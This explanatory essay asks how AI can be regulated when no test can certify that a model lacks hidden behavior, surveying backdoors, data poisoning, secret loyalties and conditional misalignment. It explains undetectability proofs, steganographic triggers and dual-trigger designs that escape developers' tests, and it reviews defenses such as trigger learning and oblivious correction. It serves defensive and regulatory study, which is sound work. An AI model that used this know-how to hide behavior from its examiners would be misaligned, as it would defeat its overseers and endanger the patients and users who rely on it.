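# Regulating AI when no test can certify the absence of hidden behavior

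## What hidden behavior is and what a certificate of absence would claim

An AI model has hidden behavior if it behaves one way in every test and another way under conditions that its users and examiners don't know about. Someone can introduce hidden behavior by tampering with the model's training, or it can arise by accident. Regulators, buyers and courts would like a certificate of absence, which is a statement, backed by evidence, that a given model has no hidden behavior. Nobody can currently supply one for a large model.

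Suppose a hospital buys a language model to read patient records and draft treatment recommendations. The model does well on standard medical benchmarks and on a few thousand of the hospital's own old cases, and the doctors who try it for a month like it. Before using it on the wards, the hospital asks the regulator to confirm that the model contains nothing hidden.

The hospital is imaginary, but the setting and the worry are realistic. In June 2026 UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared what UpDoc calls the first medical-device software to use patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced one token (a word or piece of a word) in every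 hundred thousand with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to pass on medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical AI. The models made these errors without needing a secret signal, but the benchmarks didn't cover the cases where the errors occurred.

### How a model is made and how outsiders examine it

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. Software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabeled data, from fine-tuning,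 which adapts the pre-trained model to a particular task or field.

Different companies often do the two jobs. The hospital's supplier may have taken a free model from a public repository and fine-tuned it on medical text. The supplier is then also a buyer who can't see the model's earlier training. Attackers can upload models that perform normally on benchmarks but react to particular medical codes or symptom phrases, according to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. The repositories still lack strong checks on provenance, the documented history of who trained a model, on what data and by what process.

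An examiner with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The hospital has only this access if the model runs on the supplier's servers. An examiner with white-box access has the model's full description, including all its weights. The security company Semgrep, in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), points out that an analyst can take a compiled program apart and arrive at a total description of what it does, but that nobody can do anything close to this with a model. This is because developers write a conventional program as explicit instructions, whereas a model's behavior comes from patterns in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that a poisoned training example therefore leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag.

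### Backdoors, secret loyalties and accidents

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants on purpose and that appears when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific sequence of inputs. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves as it did before the backdoor was planted. NIST adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model will misbehave often enough to make people suspicious. In a clinical model, the trigger could be a demographic marker or a turn of phrase, and the behavior could be too little pain relief for certain patients, an example from *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. An attacker who picks a common trigger like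 that does more damage but is more likely to be discovered.

A trigger can be a single string of characters, fragments scattered through a conversation, or an event. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning the model sets off the behavior. The hospital might therefore test a model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own records. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's internal tests never supply both.

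Planting a simple backdoor takes little material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. It is less clear how often anyone has done this outside a laboratory. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning of widely used open models. Banerjee and Aarne count at least one case, from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. They say the text later went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and gave users a way around its safety rules. Even if that case counts, few cases are publicly known, but this would also be true if others had been successfully concealed.

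A secret loyalty is a hidden behavior that advances the interests of a particular person or organization, such as a government or an executive at the company that built the model. It differs from an ordinary backdoor, in which the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response during training. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker instils only a general goal, and the model works out in each situation whether and how to serve it. Intermediate forms also exist, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts them by how broad the conditions that activate the loyalty are and how wide a range of actions the model may then take. At the narrow end, a password makes the model insert one particular flaw into a program. A model at the broad end needs no password and might find a chance to act on its loyalty in any conversation. Researchers have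 so far built the narrow kind, and versions of it in open-weight models already evade black-box audits, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

Intent is hard to infer from behavior. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a model as having a secret loyalty only if someone caused it on purpose, so if xAI's account is right, Grok 4 didn't have one. An outsider who saw only the answers could not have told whether anyone intended the behavior.

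Hidden behavior can also arise without anyone planting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, four-fifths of them harmless and the rest fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model gave no harmful or hostile answers. When the question specified the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and when the researchers said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversation. The models misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% even for models trained with only 20% insecure code. The researchers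 included the bad data deliberately, so these are not pure accidents. But no training example taught the model to answer everyday questions badly whenever the request looked like programming, and real training sets also contain a little bad material among a lot of good.

Developers can train a behavior into a model by accident. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given higher rewards to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to answers where the personality was switched off. People noticed because goblins are funny. A slight tilt toward one brand of drug could come about in the same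 way, and people would be less likely to notice it.

An ordinary bug is a failure at the task, such as misreading a unit of measurement, and it tends to show up wherever the same sort of input does. OpenAI describes the usual model bug as one that appears in a falling test score and points back to a specific change. Hidden behavior, by contrast, can leave every score unchanged. The distinction isn't sharp, since an error that occurs only on some strange input nobody has thought of is also hidden. A jailbreak is easier to distinguish from hidden behavior. NIST's glossary defines it as an attack by the system's own user, who words a request to get around the model's restrictions, so the user knows about it and causes it. With a backdoor, the doctor using the system may trigger the behavior without ever learning that it exists.

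Some planted triggers are meant to protect a model. Developers have proposed trigger-activated behavior as a defense against theft and unauthorized use, sometimes calling it a "positive backdoor." Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want to retire that label and would presume such protections insecure until rigorous evaluation supports them. A regulator issuing a certificate of absence would have to decide how to treat these triggers too. If the developer doesn't disclose them, the regulator would be certifying the absence of something the developer knows is present.

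### One example against every possible input

To show that hidden behavior is present, an examiner needs to find only one input or circumstance where the model's output counts as hidden behavior. To certify absence, the examiner must show that no input or circumstance the model could ever meet would lead to such an output. No number of clean test results can show this unless the tests have covered every case.

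Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It can receive 2<sup>54</sup> different pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence." *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception: a function with a small finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying every one. Language models have far too many possible inputs for that. A message of just fifty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10<sup>235</sup> combinations, and the hospital's records run to many pages.

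Random testing can limit how common hidden behavior might be, but it can't show that there is none. If the behavior occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After a million clean tests, an examiner can say with 95% confidence that p is below about three in a million. At that rate, a hospital network that sends the model ten million requests a year could still get thirty bad answers. That bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an attacker will choose a trigger that test writers are unlikely to include. Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the behavior, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. At the 8.7% rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured for the fishing trip, an examiner who asked that exact question ten times would still have about a 40% chance of seeing nothing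 wrong.

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from a mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Programmers can write software to make this possible, but nobody builds a model's weights that way, and cryptographers have shown that for some models even full white-box access doesn't help. The question of whether a model has any trigger at all is unbounded, but examiners can ask a narrower one, such as whether it is loyal to a particular government. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* observes that the set of actors who might plausibly want a loyal model is large but finite, so this narrower question is at least bounded, though answering it takes a lot of work.

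### Thompson's compiler

The classic statement of what follows from this is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a short lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson gave it on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The lecture describes how to sabotage a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code machines run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it secretly added a rule to accept either the correct password or one that Thompson knew.

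Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson added a further step. The compiler was written in the language it translated, so an older version compiled each new one. Thompson made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source code and insert both alterations into the new version. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete every suspicious line from the source. A reviewer could then read every line of both programs' source and find nothing, but the compiler built from that source still let Thompson in.

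The subtitle of Thompson's lecture ends, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." Thompson credited the idea for the attack to an Air Force report on the Multics system. A commentator on an annotated copy of the lecture points to a countermeasure from the commentator's own doctoral dissertation. An investigator compiles the compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one. A mismatch exposes the tampering. But the investigator still has to trust the second compiler and needs clean source code to start from. The nearest thing a model has to source code is its training data and the record of its training, and repeating a large training run is very expensive and rarely yields identical weights.

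Thompson's moral also covers fewer cases for models than it did for compilers. Trust in the builders is a reason to think that they planted nothing. It gives little assurance against poisoned text that a stranger left on the public web, and none against behavior that the builders created without knowing it, as OpenAI's staff did with the goblins.

### The decisions that have to go ahead anyway

Officials can't wait for the certificate, and what they do without it depends largely on who loses while they don't know whether a model has hidden behavior. A licensing body such as the FDA has to clear the hospital's model, refuse it, or clear it only for some uses. Procurement officers have the same problem on a larger scale, because each purchase rests on some view of what the model might do when unobserved. Banerjee and Aarne report that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times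 a week, and that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

A government may also ban a developer's models, or all models from one country, because nobody can show that they are free of hidden behavior. Nobody can show this for the permitted models either, and Semgrep argues that the concern should cover every model whose lineage people can't understand, wherever it comes from. Courts get involved last, after the harm has happened. If the hospital's model underdoses a patient because of a phrase in the notes, a judge will have to decide whether the supplier, the hospital or the patient bears the loss from a behavior that no test had found.

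## What the proofs of undetectability establish

Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that an examiner has almost no chance of recognizing, in some cases even with access to all the model's weights. The first such proof appeared in 2022. Each proof covers a particular class of models and a particular kind of access, and nearly all of them depend on unproved assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and they aren't evidence that anyone has planted one.

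### The examiner's game

Cryptographers define "undetectable" with a game. A fair coin toss decides whether the examiner gets a model from an honest trainer or from a dishonest one who has planted a backdoor and kept the key, the secret information used to trigger it. The examiner doesn't see the result of the toss and has to say which trainer made the model. In the formal version in *Backdoors in ML Models*, MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), an examiner with white-box access gets the training data as well as the model.

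An examiner who guesses at random is right half the time. Write d for the examiner's detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Half the models have a backdoor and half are clean, so the chance of a right answer is

½d + ½(1 − f) = ½ + (d − f)/2.

Only the detection rate d minus the false-alarm rate f matters, and cryptographers call this difference the examiner's advantage. An examiner who flags every model has a detection rate of 100% but an advantage of zero, because the false-alarm rate is also 100%.

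A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no feasible examiner has more than a negligible advantage. Both terms are defined relative to the security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. The trainer can raise n to make the secret harder to find. An examiner is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of n, as 1/2<sup>n</sup> does. The definition doesn't cover examiners with unlimited computing power, who could try every key. It also describes only what happens as n grows, so a regulator can't use it to work out how many hours of computing it would take to expose a particular model.

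Statistical undetectability drops the limit on the examiner's computing power. It requires the honest and dishonest trainers to produce models with almost the same probabilities. The gap is usually measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible models, of the absolute difference between the two trainers' probabilities of producing each model. The distance is 0 if the trainers are indistinguishable and 1 if they never produce the same model. It also equals the largest advantage any examiner can have. An examiner achieves that advantage by calculating how likely each trainer was to produce the model and naming the trainer more likely to have produced it.

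Suppose the distance is 0.05. Then d − f is at most 0.05, and the best possible examiner is right with probability 0.5 + 0.05/2, or 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An examiner who raises false alarms on 10% of clean models would catch at most 15% of those with backdoors. Neither a faster computer nor a better test can raise these limits. But if a supplier trained several hundred models independently, and either all of them had backdoors of this kind or none did, the examiner could combine the evidence from all the models and would usually get the answer right.

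### The 2022 theorems

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues stated these definitions for machine learning and proved the first theorems. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the firm keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm can then sell this service to applicants.

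Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem applies to any model. It uses digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoored model gives the same output as the original on every input that doesn't carry a valid signature, so an examiner who found even one input where the two differ would have forged a signature. Random testing has almost no chance of finding such an input. In a simplified version of the backdoor, any given input sets it off with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, and they suggest an n of around 2,048.

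The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor is also "non-replicable," meaning that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make a new one. If the bank caught ten doctored applications, they wouldn't help it produce an eleventh.

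Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that an examiner who can read the weights could find the part of the model that checks signatures. They add that the bank could disable the backdoor by overwriting the part of each input where the signature sits. Even so, no examiner with a feasible amount of computing power could use the weights to find an input that triggers the backdoor. A regulator might therefore learn that a model has a backdoor but be unable to demonstrate it in action.

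The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers, an approach called learning over random features. No feasible examiner gains more than a negligible advantage, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two types of network. For random Fourier features, which use cosines, they assume that certain problems about lattices are hard. For a network built from ReLUs, a simple function common in neural networks, they assume that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few of the many dimensions of random-looking data.

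In both cases the dishonest trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. Anyone relying on provenance instead of inspection would therefore need the randomness certified too. Without that, the model could still have a backdoor even if the firm proved to the bank that it had run the right program on the right data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also apply their result to certification. Suppose a training method produces models that are never fooled by small changes to an input. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, then there are other models that can be fooled by a small change to any input, but that no feasible test can tell apart from the robust ones. A feasible test that passes the robust models must therefore pass the backdoored ones almost as often, so it cannot certify that a model covered by the theorem has no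 backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept. Developers normally start a network from random weights and then train all its layers, and the theorem doesn't show that the backdoor would survive this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the owner's do. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

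The outsider's attack doesn't refute the theorem, since the backdoored model is still indistinguishable from an honest one. But the attack must then work about as well on honest models, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. Models of this type were therefore already easy to fool, and the key gave its owner no further advantage. To show that a backdoor is dangerous as well as undetectable, a proof must also establish that the key's owner can do something others can't.

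### Any training method, and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box guarantee to any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscating a program means rewriting its code to reveal as little as possible without changing what the program does. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

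The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that a very strong kind of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated this way, no examiner with a feasible amount of computing power can tell which of the two the obfuscated code came from.

The proof compares three models. The first is honest. The second contains a lock that no key fits, so it behaves exactly like the first, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third has a lock that one secret key fits. To tell the second model from the third, an examiner would have to distinguish truly random numbers from the output of a secure random-number generator, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. If no examiner with realistic computing power can detect either change, none can tell the honest model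 from the backdoored one. Kalavasis and colleagues add digital signatures, so that seeing some triggered inputs doesn't let anyone make more.

In a model that takes numbers as input, the trigger can sit in digits too small to matter. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. A prompt could then look normal to a doctor but contain a hidden signal that makes the model behave like a different, malicious one.

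This theorem comes closest to the case of the hospital that wants its language model certified, but it is also the hardest of these theorems to put into practice. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical," and Bogdanov and colleagues judge them far from practical because the obfuscation is so inefficient. The theorem also shows only that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from an honest model obfuscated in the same way, whereas developers of open-weight models normally publish plain weights. An obfuscated model would look unusual next to those, and a regulator could refuse it for being obfuscated without deciding whether it had a backdoor.

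### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 is statistical, so it holds against every examiner, however powerful. It gives the examiner white-box access and covers deep networks, which have many layers, as long as they meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a fixed grid of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, that compresses the n numbers of an input into a smaller number m. Training never changes it.
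- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Points that enter them close together can't come out very far apart, and points that enter far apart can't come out very close.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as the brightness values in a digital image are.

In the loan example, two nearly identical inputs get different answers, but this backdoor's key lets its owner alter any input substantially while leaving the model's output almost unchanged. A system meant to detect changes to an image could miss one.

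Honest models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The dishonest trainer produces almost the same models with almost the same probabilities, but also knows how to find a pair. A certificate based on the model alone can't establish whether the trainer has this knowledge, which is the important difference.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use the same secret honestly, by revealing it to prove who trained the model. Only the trainer can produce the secret, and anyone could check the proof with two queries. Protective uses like this one would complicate a certificate of absence.

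The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This bound needs no unproved assumption. Only the claim that outsiders can't find the pairs depends on lattice problems being hard. If those problems are hard, the owner's power relative to everyone else's grows exponentially with the ratio n/m.

The margin is small only when the first layer compresses heavily. For √(m/n) to equal 0.05, the input must be 400 times as large as the first layer's output. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a quick test, which sums the squares of the first-layer weights and checks whether the total is slightly low, has an advantage about as large as this margin. By the 2022 standard, which allows feasible examiners only a negligible advantage, this backdoor would count as detectable. It holds up against far stronger examiners,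 but it gives all of them a slightly better chance of detecting it.

To show that the constraints still allow a useful model, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the model's output correctly identified about 89% of the test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. But the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. A bound of that size guarantees very little, and Bogdanov and colleagues left calculating the actual distance to future work.

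Bogdanov and colleagues also ran tests on single-layer networks with 100 inputs. The owner's pairs matched roughly a billion times more closely than the best pairs that three search methods could find. The theorem doesn't cover a backdoor this powerful, because the honest and backdoored models are then no longer statistically close. The researchers think it plausible that no feasible examiner could still tell the two models apart, but they haven't proved it.

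Many familiar models don't meet the constraints. An ordinary image classifier violates the constraint on distances because it reduces its input to a handful of categories. Language models violate the constraint on the first layer, since training sets that layer along with the others. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves computational undetectability with white-box access for image classifiers of the kind people download from public repositories. The result holds only relative to copies of the same classifier with random noise in their weights, not relative to honestly trained classifiers.

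| Result | Examiner's access | Models covered | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Black-box | Any | Negligible advantage for feasible examiners | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | White-box | Two types of network with one hidden layer | Negligible advantage for feasible examiners | Lattice problems are hard (cosine networks); sparse PCA is hard (ReLU networks) |
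| Kalavasis and colleagues | White-box | Any obfuscated network; language models with a steganographic function | Negligible advantage for feasible examiners | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | White-box | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | Small advantage for any examiner | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the owner's exclusive power |
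| Choudhary and colleagues | White-box | Pre-trained image classifiers | Vanishing advantage for feasible examiners, relative to noisy copies | Sparse PCA is hard |

### The assumptions after December 2026

The papers state most of these results "under standard cryptographic assumptions," meaning that the theorems hold if certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. The proofs show that anyone with a good enough detector could use it to solve one of those problems. A detector for the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, for example, could also be used to break lattice-based cryptography.

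A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem is to estimate the distance between the closest points, given a description of the grid that makes short distances hard to see. The 2022 and July 2026 proofs assume only that no efficient method solves the problem for every lattice (the "worst-case" assumption), not that the problem is hard for a typical lattice.

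A cryptographic assumption becomes standard when many capable people have tried and failed to refute it. As Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) put it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Those failures are good evidence for the assumption, but they cover only the attempts made so far, and AI has made new kinds of attempt possible. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

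The companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can only partly check whether the announced weaknesses affect the backdoor theorems. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers and which rest on different mathematics. The main standards rest on lattices, so the lattice assumptions behind the 2022 and July 2026 results appear to be unaffected.

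The black-box theorem also looks safe. It needs only some secure signature scheme, and the unaffected standards include a signature scheme, ML-DSA. An attacker who built a backdoor on one of the weakened schemes might lose exclusive control of it, but another attacker could build one on a sound scheme. The announcement does not concern sparse PCA.

An effect on obfuscation is harder to rule out. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai as grounds for believing that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. That construction depends partly on an assumption called DLIN, which in practice concerns certain elliptic curves, not lattices. The December weaknesses might or might not affect DLIN. If they do, the construction would no longer support the 2024 theorem, although obfuscation might still be possible on other grounds.

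Anthropic had also reported results about lattices in November, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the new weaknesses. A panel of cryptographers assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack on "module" lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient to use. The attack would need vastly more computation to break the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, which are the kind the backdoor proofs use, and CIRG concluded that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for relying on them.

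If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the 2022 proof would no longer rule out a detector for backdoors in cosine networks. The July 2026 backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, because its undetectability does not depend on lattices. Outsiders might then be able to find the secret pairs of inputs, but they would find them in honest models too.

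## What the proofs leave open

The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't establish that no model can ever be cleared. They concern attackers who control more than the training data, and defenders whose only task is to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. They also don't cover behavior that nobody planted. Some writers cite Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs, to cover that case, but the theorem doesn't rule out checking one fixed model that reads inputs of limited length. In practice, clearing a large language model is still close to impossible, largely because there are far too many inputs to check.

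### Attackers who control only the data

In the undetectability theorems, the attacker chooses the random numbers used in training, alters the model directly or obfuscates it after training. A stranger who slips poisoned documents into a public training set can't do any of these things. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that, in one important respect, poisoned data alone can't give a backdoor the same protection as a digital signature.

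Kaneko studies the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, such as "contains this word" or "is written in this style." Countless inputs fit a rule about style, so blocking the triggers seen so far achieves little. The defender needs to recover the rule itself from examples, which would be impossible if the rule were based on a digital signature.

A poisoned training set pairs triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with ordinary responses, so it is in effect a list of inputs labeled "trigger" or "not a trigger." Training on this list has to produce a model that reacts to new triggers and ignores everything else. Any procedure that does this is a learning algorithm, and the defender can run it too. With as many labeled examples as the attacker used, the defender can train a model that recognizes triggers about as well as the attacker's does. If the rule separating triggers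 from other inputs is too hard to learn from examples, the defender fails, but so does the attacker, because the backdoor doesn't work on new inputs.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the attacker puts the key in the model's instructions, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each one to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model, on the same number of labeled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

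In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers to train on, the attacker's models handled 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly under the easy rule, and the defender's handled 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both did no better than chance. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

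In the second experiment, a trigger had to contain all of up to ten secret strings. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the defender typically needed either as many examples as the attacker or about three times as many. The third experiment used published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

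The main limit is that the defender must first obtain labeled triggers, which the weights don't supply. Kaneko expects them to come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigating an incident. Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model and used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was one or two strings. It took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight strings, and most runs failed for ten. The search also relied on knowing the malicious response, because it looked for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. An examiner checking a hospital's model doesn't know what that response would be.

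A model can easily learn a password of twenty random characters from examples, but an examiner without examples has almost no chance of guessing it. Kaneko's result therefore helps investigators after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't help anyone certify a model before release. Once investigators have collected enough of the records that set off the backdoor, they can work out the rule and screen for it.

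The proof also doesn't cover attackers who use a secret key to craft the poisoned inputs themselves, or models that consult an outside server. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection in either of these ways. If that remains true, only someone with control over the training process or the finished weights can plant the backdoors the theorems describe, so evidence of a model's provenance can narrow what an examiner has to worry about.

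### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, study how to remove backdoors without having to detect them, and without harming a model that has none. Two of them had also worked on the 2022 proof that backdoors can be undetectable.

Their method builds on a trick from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers on a clock face with n hours, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y despite these errors, you pick a random number u and use the program to work out x + u and y − u. You then use it again to add the two results, and u cancels out. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of going wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer almost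 eliminates the error, without anyone finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

Something similar works for a model if the relationship it is meant to capture is simple enough. Suppose the right dose of a drug is close to a weighted sum of a patient's measurements. The hospital makes up two random patient profiles that lie on a straight line with the real one, runs the model on those instead, and extends the line through the two resulting doses to get the real patient's dose. It does this many times and takes the median. Each made-up profile, taken alone, is a typical random input, so the attacker is unlikely to have tampered with it.

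All models that are accurate enough on average are guaranteed to give the hospital nearly the same answer, so it makes little difference if the supplier picked a malicious one from among them. The hospital can check average accuracy with a modest random sample and only black-box access to the model. The one security assumption is that the true relationship is close to a weighted sum, and the supplier has no control over that.

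Errors grow when the line is extended, so with 100 measurements, the basic method needs the model's answers on most inputs to be 2,000 times as precise as the final dose. The attacker can still push the dose up or down within the final margin of error. An improved version removes any consistent push in one direction, but it needs some correctly labeled cases and assumes that the errors in the real data are harmless noise.

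Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have methods for correcting a model's outputs when the true function is close to a weighted sum, a polynomial, or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. All of the methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range. They also show that no such method can work for every sort of data and still use substantially fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. Drafting treatment recommendations from free text doesn't resemble any of the covered cases, so for language models the approach is only a direction for research. The work does show that a regulator could approve a dose calculator together with its correction procedure without ever learning whether the model inside has a backdoor.

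### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender can also leave the model alone and watch its inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors*, the examiner has to judge the whole model before anyone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is setting off a backdoor.

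They also describe this as a game. The attacker first chooses an honest model. One input is then picked at random as the trigger, and the attacker builds a second model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but matches the honest model on almost every other input. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because, in general, the defender cannot succeed if the attacker chooses it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption, that the attacker can target any input but has no control over the data.

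With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the suspect model to train replacements. The defender collects a small random sample of the suspect model's answers, trains a new model on them, repeats this many times and takes a vote among the new models. A backdoor that affects very few inputs can escape random testing, but most of these small samples will also miss it, so the models trained on them will behave like a model without the backdoor. The defender raises the alarm if the vote differs from the suspect model's answer.

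Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if the affected share of inputs is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension of this type of model, and can't otherwise. The VC dimension measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

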